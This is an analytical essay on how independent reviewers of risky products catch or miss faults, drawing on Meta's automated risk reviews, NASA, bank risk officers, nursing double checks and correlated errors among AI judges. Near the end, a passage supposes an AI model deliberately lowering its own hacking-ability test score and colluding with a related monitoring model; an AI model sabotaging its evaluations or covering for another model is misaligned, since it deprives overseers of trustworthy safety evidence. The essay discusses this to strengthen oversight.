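Under Meta's old system, human risk assessors had to approve product and feature updates before the company released them to billions of users. Current and former employees trace the privacy review requirement to a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

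According to internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, May 2025). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that identified the risks and set requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but the team could choose it, for instance for new kinds of risk.

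As NPR described it, Meta's plan let builders supply the answers that determined the verdict, confirm their own compliance and decide whether a person would review their work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

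Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts still handled new and complex issues. It said it audited the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

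Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller defence in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He called NPR's account a mischaracterisation and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write rules in advance, for example about deleting data, and software applies them. Any issue that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person. He did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decisions.

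This is a fair answer to the fear that a machine now assesses risk on its own, but a weaker answer to the charge of self-approval. Even a rule written by Meta's best privacy lawyer depends on a product team's description of its own product. If the team leaves something out, the software may have nothing to flag.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, said technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported number of cuts at more than 100.

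Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, wrote that by March 2026 AI did a first pass on most of Meta's risk reviews, while experts double-checked for accuracy and concentrated on new and high-impact cases. Meta aims to make manual work the fallback. It does tens of thousands of these reviews a year, or at least 80 every working day, which explains why it wanted help.

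The software now fills in some of the paperwork and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, which could reduce self-approval. A scan might reveal that a feature collects birth dates even if nobody mentioned it on the form. But Protti was promoting the programme, and the post includes no error rates, audit results, or information on whether product teams still choose when a person reviews their work.

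Meta has published better numbers on a related system, which approves code changes. Within a year, AI tools had helped to more than double the amount of code in a typical change, and human reviewers were falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes the system, which scores the risk of each change, and checks and approves those that qualify. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

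The automated system handles changes it has already classed as low-risk. These should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so the result doesn't show that automated review is better. A fairer test would give similar low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results. The system does have an advantage over a questionnaire, because the author of a change doesn't rate its risk. But a bug in a payment page is easier to define than harm to a teenager, so success with code is little evidence that the same approach would work for product risk. When AI both writes and reviews the code, it may also miss its own mistakes.

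Critics of Meta's automation may also cite a 2026 breach. Between about April 17 and May 31, hackers used a flaw in Instagram's AI support chatbot to take over as many as 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). The account recovery tool sent password reset links without checking that the email address belonged to the account. A good review should catch that flaw, but human reviewers also miss bugs, and reports on the breach don't describe how Meta reviewed the chatbot before launch.

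Meta could settle much of the argument with the method from Gujarat. It could give a random 1% of the projects that received an instant decision to reviewers who don't know what the software decided and who can inspect the product as well as the questionnaire. Then it could publish how often the reviewers' decisions differ from the software's. This would take a few hundred reviews a year. Meta says it already audits its automated decisions, so it may have some of the figures.

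## What makes a reviewer independent

Companies often call a reviewer independent when they mean only that the reviewer works in another department. Several arrangements determine whether that person can reach an unwelcome finding and report it, and an outsider can check each of them.

### Six things to check

| Part of independence | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who receives the findings first? | The head of product edits the draft |
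| Budget | Who can cut the money for the review? | The project under review pays for it |
| Career prospects | Who appoints, promotes and dismisses the reviewer? | The reviewer's next job is on the product team |
| Choice of method | Who picks the tests and decides when there have been enough? | The builders supply a list of approved tests |
| Access to information | Can the reviewer open the test logs without asking the builders? | The reviewer sees only a summary |
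| Freedom to publish | Can the findings go further without the decision-maker's permission? | A contract forbids it |

A reviewer can be more independent in some of these ways than in others. A professor who tests a model without pay has a secure job and an independent budget, but may have access only to the version customers use and may have to agree to confidentiality.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines the independence of OpenAI's safety reviewers. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leadership and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the published framework listed no protection against removal. The board could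 veto the leadership's decision, but it relied on information from groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

Caputo's remedy comes from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. Interest on securities it owns funds the Fed, so Congress doesn't set its budget. An AI company could let its board ratify appointments to the safety group, protect members from dismissal and set money aside for their work. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. It would also make an incompetent reviewer harder to remove.

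### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers use a shorter list: technical, managerial and financial independence. In critical projects they arrange "independent verification and validation" (IV&V), in which people other than the developers check whether the software matches its specification and does the job its users need. The engineering association IEEE publishes the main standard for this work, IEEE 1012. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, cites the 2012 edition in requiring reviewers to have all three kinds of independence and to be seen to have them.

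The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains the three terms. Reviewers have technical independence if they took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they must share a simulator with the developers, they should test the simulator first, because a fault in it could hide the same error from both teams.

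Managerial independence means the reviewers belong to an organisation outside the project and decide what to examine, how to examine it, and which problems to pursue. They should give their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, so that nobody has time to soften them. Financial independence means someone outside the project controls the review budget. Otherwise a project that is running late can spend the review money on catching up.

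These definitions cover most of the six parts but include little about access to information or freedom to publish. This gap matters less in defence work, where the customer often hires the reviewers and can demand the developer's files. An AI developer often arranges the review of its own model, and then it also controls what the reviewers can see and disclose.

The Council describes four common arrangements:

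| Arrangement | Who reviews | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation that answers to a part of the customer not involved in development | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company that gets its orders and money from the same managers as the developers | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | A team in the developer's company that reports to different managers | Some technical and managerial, but less than in the modified form |
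| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers under the same managers | Only what the reviewers' own integrity supplies |

An AI company's risk department counts as an internal reviewer at best. Internal reviewers do cost less than independent ones, because they already know the system. The US Air Force told the Council that independent reviewers caught errors everyone else would have missed, and that their presence alone made developers more careful. It also said that findings took longer to arrive when the reviewers were further from the developers. These were the Air Force's impressions of its own projects, and the Council gives no measurements to support them.

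### Competence, authority and distance

A reviewer can be independent without being competent to do the review. Some technology companies set up ethics boards, panels that advise them from outside the normal chain of command. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier think such a board could examine how a company manages risk, but that most members would lack the very specific expertise needed, and a part-time board might not have enough time.

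Authority is a reviewer's power to make its findings affect the builder's decisions. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology, but the board had no power to make the company consult it. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members were independent enough to resign.

Distance is whether the reviewer is a different person from the builder, works in a different department or belongs to a different organisation. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 grades reviewers on this scale, and anyone can see where a reviewer sits on it. But the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired were outsiders, and they still passed plants that broke the limits. In contrast, one US Navy laboratory writes the software for the Navy's Trident submarines and another checks it. The Council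 still counts this arrangement as classical because the laboratories have separate management and money.

### Two imperfect reviewers

Suppose an internal team can read every test log and veto the launch of the invoice agent, but its members get a bonus only if it launches. An outside evaluator has no financial tie to the company, but gets one week with the finished agent, sees no logs and can only give an opinion.

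If the agent sometimes pays the same invoice twice, the internal team will probably find the fault and stop the launch, because customers would notice within days and the bonuses would be at risk even if the launch went ahead. The outside evaluator may never happen to send a duplicate invoice, and so could miss the fault.

Borderline results are harder to judge. Suppose the agent pays 1 in 40 forged invoices when the limit is 1 in 50. The internal team can argue that the test forgeries were unusually good, and its members have an incentive to believe that. The outside evaluator has no such incentive, but it has only a week for testing and would need several thousand forgeries to reliably tell 1 in 40 from 1 in 50.

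An internal review team protects mainly against faults that would soon hurt the company. It protects less well against doubtful test results, and against harm that affects third parties or appears after bonuses are paid. An outside evaluator that is allowed to publish protects against flattering public claims, because it gives customers and regulators a second opinion, but it does little to prevent a launch.

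For a single launch, the internal team probably protects more than an outside reviewer, because it can stop the release. This is clearest when a company publishes a model's weights, which can't be recalled if a warning comes the next day. Over many launches, an outside reviewer may protect more. If the internal team accepts a slightly worse result each time, nobody inside the company gains by pointing it out, but an outsider who tests every version can publish the trend.

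A veto held by a compromised reviewer could also give executives the false sense of security that critics of extra lines of defence warn about. But the internal team is easier to improve than the outside reviewer. The company can immediately stop tying the team's bonuses to the launch, while giving an outsider full access and a veto is a much bigger change. The experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest, however, that some bias would remain in the internal team even without those bonuses.

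### Risk officers in the financial crisis

The closest thing to a large test of these arrangements comes from banks in 2007 and 2008. The chief risk officer is a bank's risk reviewer.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the risk functions of 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

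Banks whose risk functions scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk during it, measured as the average fall in share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. They also had fewer bad loans. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, their tail risk was 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method. The average loss on those worst days was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function went with a modestly smaller loss of roughly 4.1% to 4.4%.

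The score measures status more than independence. A risk officer among the five best-paid executives has influence, but may have a lot to lose by annoying the chief executive.

Reporting lines were the subject of a second study. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found usable information for 85 North American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they compared banks by whom the chief risk officer reported to:

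| Chief risk officer reported to | Banks | Share return compared with the remaining banks |
|---|---|---|
| The board of directors | 7 | About 24 percentage points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | About 28 percentage points lower |

The gap is very large, but it rests on 13 banks, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of it. Simply having a chief risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference to returns. Share returns also measure only how the owners fared, and a failing bank hurts other people too.

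Neither study can show that the arrangements caused the results. A cautious bank may both lend carefully and give its risk officer a reporting line to the board, in which case adding that line at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation, because banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in the years that followed and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. They took further statistical tests as evidence that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole effect. However, they concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate, and Aebi and colleagues had no way to separate them.

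The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to create these posts with banks that already had them, and banks just above the thresholds with banks just below. They found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and they found weak evidence that the officer increased it. They cite earlier work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who also found that banks took more risk after hiring a risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing", the feeling that a good deed permits a bad one.

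This is evidence against expecting the post alone to improve safety. It doesn't refute the reporting-line result, because the Act required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, and the researchers couldn't see whether the officer did. An AI company that appoints a head of risk under pressure from a regulator is in much the same position as these banks.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They attribute this to boards pushing banks to take risks that shareholders liked. Those directors were independent of the managers but still wanted what the shareholders wanted. A director of an AI company who has no ties to management may likewise want the share price to rise.

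### NASA's safety offices

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's heat protection during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

For 17 years, NASA was warned that its safety staff were not independent enough of the programmes they checked. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and no ties to those programmes. NASA set up an office at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 congressional auditors recommended funding safety staff centrally, but NASA never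 did. A review team in 1999 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission.

The safety office at the Johnson Space Center depended on the shuttle programme for part of its money, which was hard to see on an organisation chart. The National Research Council classed the office as managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle programme.

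NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the Board found that safety staff in the programme stayed silent and often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The engineers who studied the foam strike during the flight had the right expertise, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct contact with mission managers.

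Funding was only part of the problem. From 1996, NASA handed much of its safety work to a contractor and lost many of its own experts, and central funding alone wouldn't have brought them back. Oversight from a greater distance didn't help much either. In November 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an oversight body Congress had created after an earlier fatal fire, reviewed the new contract and found no unacceptable risks. Nobody can know whether better-funded safety staff would have saved Columbia, because NASA had grown used to foam strikes over many flights.

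The 2002 task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch. The Board thought this imperfect but agreed that such a function must be able to stop flight preparations. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control the technical requirements and every exception to them. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a part that failed a requirement would then need approval from someone with no launch date to meet. NASA later created such an authority, the forerunner of today's technical authorities, who can send a decision up a level by objecting to it.

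### The Nimrod's independent adviser

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had written it, with QinetiQ, a separate defence company, as independent adviser.

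*The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Among the companies, it blames BAE Systems most, but it also holds the adviser, QinetiQ, partly responsible for endorsing the case without doing its job properly.

QinetiQ was a separate company from the one whose work it was advising on, but nobody insisted on a real check. Haddon-Cave found that the project team gave the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, didn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully, never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and signed it off anyway. If a client barely reads the main reports, its adviser can do poor work for a long time before anyone complains.

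The inquiry also identified habits that make a weak safety case look sound. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, these included writing the case to reach the desired answer and auditing the process that produced the document instead of checking whether its contents were right. An AI company would repeat the second mistake if its auditors confirmed that a reviewer had signed every risk claim but never looked at the tests behind any of those claims.

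QinetiQ asked a retired judge, Robert Nelson, to examine the criticisms and how to keep its safety work independent and effective. On his advice, it created the post of group safety director (GovConWire, 2010). This gives safety staff a senior person to report to, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads safety reports.

Evidence of work is a better sign of independence. A company can ask which logs the reviewer opened, which tests the reviewer reran, and which claims were narrowed after review. If a reviewer passes every claim for a year, the builders may be very careful or the reviewer may not be checking. The company could find out by planting an error. For example, it could send the reviewer a practice claim that the fraud test used 4,000 invoices, attach a log that shows only 40, and see whether anyone objects.

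## When separate reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose a fraud analyst reviews the invoice agent's forgery test. The analyst works in another department, has no bonus at stake and can open every log. But the analyst and the builders test with the same 4,000 forged invoices, all written by a language model. If real criminals mostly send photographs of altered paper invoices, the analyst and the builders may both pass an agent that pays those forgeries.

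A shared miss is a fault that several reviewers overlook for the same reason. Reviewers in different departments, or even different organisations, may have the same training, use the same software or make the same assumption about customers. A separate boss and a secure budget protect reviewers from pressure, but those reviewers may still rely on the same test data.

### How much a second reviewer adds

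Two reviewers' errors are statistically independent if one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. If each misses 20% of faults and their errors are independent, only 4% of faults will get past both.

Reliability engineers know from backup equipment that this is too hopeful, since two pumps in the same basement both stop when it floods. One of their simplest models, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of failures strikes every unit at once. Applied to reviewers, it gives:

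chance that all k reviewers miss a fault ≈ bm + ((1 − b)m)^k

Here m is the chance that one reviewer misses the fault, and b is the share of misses common to all of them. The first term covers the shared misses, which stay the same however many reviewers the company adds. The second is the chance that each reviewer misses the fault for a separate reason. With m at 0.2, the results are:

| Reviewers | b | Chance that all miss the fault |
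|---|---|---|
| One | – | 20% |
| Two similar | 0.5 | 11% |
| Three similar | 0.5 | 10% |
| Two dissimilar | 0.1 | 5% |

These values of m and b are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for others. A third similar reviewer adds almost nothing. Even a hundred similar reviewers would still miss 10%, while two dissimilar reviewers miss about 5%. To match that, the two similar reviewers would each have to become twice as accurate. The monetary value of the difference depends on the harm at stake.

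The model is crude because it treats all reviewers as equally good and assumes that each miss is either shared by all of them or purely individual. Some real faults are hard for most people to find but easy for a few.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write versions of the same program that would vote on each answer. The Airbus A310 used a related method in which two programs controlled its slats and flaps, and a disagreement between them triggered a disconnection. The calculations behind the voting method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

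Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

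Of the 27 versions, 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the errors had been independent, the versions' separate failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with more than one failure.

The students made mistakes in the same parts of the geometry, which were easy to get wrong. They hadn't picked up the errors from a shared teacher, because the common faults found in the first analysis all involved both universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but can give a different answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

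About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that testing catches ordinary slips but leaves behind the misconceptions people share. If that also happens in AI safety work, the faults that survive the builders' tests are more likely to be ones that a reviewer similar to the builders would also miss.

Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. They had tested only one small program, and they said voting might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Reviewers have an advantage over voting programs, because one reviewer who spots a fault may be enough to stop a launch, while a correct program can be outvoted.

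### Second signatures in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses nearly always did one. For 92.5% of these 3,563 doses the check was "primed", meaning one nurse passed on information that could influence the other, and only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check.

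The required double checks had no significant link with fewer or less serious errors. That is a poor result for primed checking, but 36 doses are far too few to show whether independent checks work. When nurses chose to do a double check that the rules didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps they checked more attentively when they had a reason to, or the more careful nurses asked for checks more often.

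Primed checking is an easy way to satisfy a rule that requires two signatures. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes how the practice grew out of such a rule for nurses, and calls it "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and one saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. A reviewer who receives the tenth minor update of the same AI model may also see no reason to repeat the whole review.

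Westbrook's team later ran a randomised simulation with planted errors to test whether truly independent checks do better. Nurses checking alone found 66% of the errors, and independent pairs found 78%. If the two nurses' errors had been independent, the pairs should have found about 89%. If the whole shortfall came from shared misses, b is about 0.6.

But some of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Westbrook reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. An independent second check helped experienced nurses a good deal but did not help those with less than five years' experience.

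Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. At one children's hospital, second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day. An American children's intensive care unit dropped mandatory checks for high-risk medicines, and errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months. This is a strong case against the primed checks that most wards do, but a weaker one against independent checks, which found more of the planted errors. However, nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

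Other research is similarly mixed. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises an earlier simulation in which pairs of nurses also found more errors than single nurses. But PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reports that a 2020 review found only one high-quality study that linked double checks to fewer errors, and none in which they reduced harm to patients.

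The loss of effort may be easier to fix than a shared misconception. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures. Those who shared the job without expecting individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well individually as people working alone, so together they found more. An AI company could likewise record which reviewer found each fault, instead of crediting the whole review team.

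### NASA's disappointing trial

A second team also adds little if it finds only what the builders would have found anyway. Around 1980, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried independent verification and validation on two projects and compared them with two similar earlier projects. All four produced ground-support software for satellites.

According to Page in *Methodology Evaluation*, the laboratory hoped that reviewers would save money by finding errors early, since the cost of correcting an error roughly doubles with each stage of development. One sign of success would be a 50% cut in the share of errors that surfaced after final testing began. But *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the reviewers neither helped the process nor improved the product.

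NASA called these projects medium-size, but a typical one had five or six people and produced 57,000 lines of code, which is small by modern standards. The laboratory's developers had also built a series of similar systems, so there may have been few errors that only an outsider would notice. Four projects are too few to settle the question, and other differences between the old and new projects could have hidden a benefit.

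NASA kept the practice. Three decades later, NASA (2012) reported in a published lesson that recent spaceflight projects had seen concrete benefits beyond those of checks by their own staff. This is the projects' own impression, so it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. Still, separate reviewers plausibly help more on a new spacecraft than on a familiar ground system, and more on a new kind of AI agent than on a change to a chatbot's greeting.

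### AI that reviews the work of AI

AI companies increasingly use AI to check the work of AI, partly because people can't read it all. Different models often make the same mistakes, so using a different model as the reviewer is less of a second opinion than it seems.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, 27 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independent errors would have led to about 115 such inputs.

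The main mistake was again in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Even when two faulty programs came from different coding tools, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs). Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, and a vaguely worded risk claim could mislead several reviewers in the same way.

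Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members failed on each of those inputs.

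The same problem affects AI judges, which are models that grade other systems' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten of them and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That sounds low, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

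effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, or about 4.8. Even a thousand judges with this correlation would provide less evidence than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. An executive who hears that ten AI reviewers all passed a model could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence.

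Choosing models from different developers should somewhat reduce shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Errors were more alike between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A company that wants the best model for both jobs may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

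Using a different kind of AI as a reviewer may not prevent shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a high effort setting. The results don't distinguish between possible causes, such as similar training and a tendency to read the criteria too literally. The human graders sometimes disagreed with one another, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable judgements.

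All these errors were accidental, but an AI system could also deliberately cause several reviewers to miss the same problem. Suppose a company asks a model to debug the software that tests that model for hacking ability. The model could lower its own score by accident through a bad repair, or deliberately if it had goals its builders didn't intend. Everyone who relied on the score would then miss the danger, whether they worked for the product team, the risk department or an outside auditor.

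Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic thinks that once AI can replace or greatly speed up top research teams, developers should carefully consider whether manipulation has made much of their key evidence unreliable.

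Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Probably only AI could read so much. But a model that searches the logs of a closely related model might overlook the same things, or cooperate with it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having people read a random sample of the logs and running another developer's model on some of them, although using the outside model could expose company secrets.

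### How to make reviewers' errors differ

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out which failures backup systems have in common and change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the systems fail differently. A company can do something similar with its reviewers.

One reviewer could test the invoice agent with forged invoices while another reads the payment code, since a flaw that no test invoice triggers may be obvious in the code. The fraud analyst could also replace some of the model's forged invoices with real forgeries from the finance department's files.

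A less skilled reviewer can be worth adding if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of faults and another misses 40%, but their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 8%, which is better than the 11% missed by two similar reviewers who each miss 20% but tend to miss the same faults. A company that already has an excellent evaluation engineer might gain more from a mediocre fraud investigator than from a second excellent engineer.

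It also helps if the second reviewer reaches a verdict before seeing the first one's. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital practice, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check.

An experiment outside medicine supports this. Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* compared groups whose members answered independently with groups whose members could influence one another. In one session, the majority was right on 24 of 25 questions in the independent condition and on 17 in the other. The gap was sometimes much smaller, and one session ended in a tie, but the influenced groups never did better.

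At an AI company, the reviewer could start with the risk claim and the raw test logs, write a verdict, and only then read the builders' analysis. The reviewer still needs to read it, because the builders may be able to explain a result that looked alarming. If the company keeps the first verdict on file, it can see how the verdict changed and whether the builders supplied new evidence or persuaded the reviewer without it.

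The company can also measure how similar its reviewers are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share, and the same method should work for people. Suppose a company plants 100 faults and two reviewers each miss 20. If their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 11 in common, b is about 0.5, and the company would gain more by replacing one of them with someone different than by hiring a third like them. The test will probably make the reviewers look better than they are, because the company can plant only the kinds of fault its staff have thought of.

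## Why legal approval is not safety approval

A company lawyer and a risk reviewer answer different questions, so legal review is not a good second check on a risk claim, even though the lawyer has different training from the engineers and didn't build the model. The risk reviewer asks whether the invoice agent will pay criminals, while the lawyer asks whether the company may sell the agent and who would have to bear the loss.

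### The company lawyer's job

A company's general counsel leads its in-house lawyers, whose client is the company itself, not its executives, its customers or the public. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Under these, a lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially must normally tell someone more senior, up to the board if necessary. The rules also allow advice on moral and social matters, so a lawyer who thinks a lawful product is dangerous may say so, but has no similar duty to report the concern to someone more senior.

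Lawyers must also keep their client's information confidential. The model rules let them reveal it to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. In California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, the exception covers only criminal acts. A lawyer there who believed that a lawful release would kill people couldn't warn the public without the company's consent.

### Lawful and dangerous, safe and unlawful

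Suppose the invoice agent will probably pay $3 million to forgers next year, and the contract limits the company's share of the losses to $200,000. If the law allows that contract, the lawyer can correctly report that the launch is lawful and the company's exposure is small, even though customers will probably lose the other $2.8 million.

A system can also be safe but legally risky. A chatbot that greets customers in an imitation of a famous actor's voice endangers nobody, but in many US states the actor could sue. A risk reviewer would be right to approve the chatbot, but that approval would not be a defence in court.

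Legal and safety review overlap, since product liability law can make a company pay for injuries that a defective product causes. But the company pays only after the injury, and the victim usually has to prove what caused it. Someone estimating liability will therefore give little weight to harms that are hard to trace, such as an attack by a stranger who downloaded a model's weights.

### How lawyers help and hinder

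Lawyers are good at holding a company to its promises. If a published safety policy promises an outside test before every launch, a risk reviewer can say that skipping the test is unwise, and a lawyer can add that it may make the policy a deceptive statement, which the US Federal Trade Commission can punish. Executives also find it hard to overrule a lawyer who says a launch is illegal. Because complaints and lawsuits go to the legal department, its staff may hear of injuries before the engineers do.

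The same lawyers know that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the company's documents. An email warning that "this agent will get somebody robbed" would help a risk reviewer, but it would also help a robbed customer sue the company. If the legal department tells staff to phone instead of writing, the next reviewer will have no written record of such warnings to check.

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, because lawyers can't advise well without the facts. It protects the communication but not the facts, so a company can't hide a test log merely by copying it to a lawyer. But if lawyers commission a whole safety investigation, its report may be privileged. The company then has a reason to keep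 the report even from its own engineers, since sharing it widely can forfeit the protection. Outsiders may get a shortened version or nothing. Even voluntary publications can have gaps, such as the legal redactions in Anthropic's risk reports.

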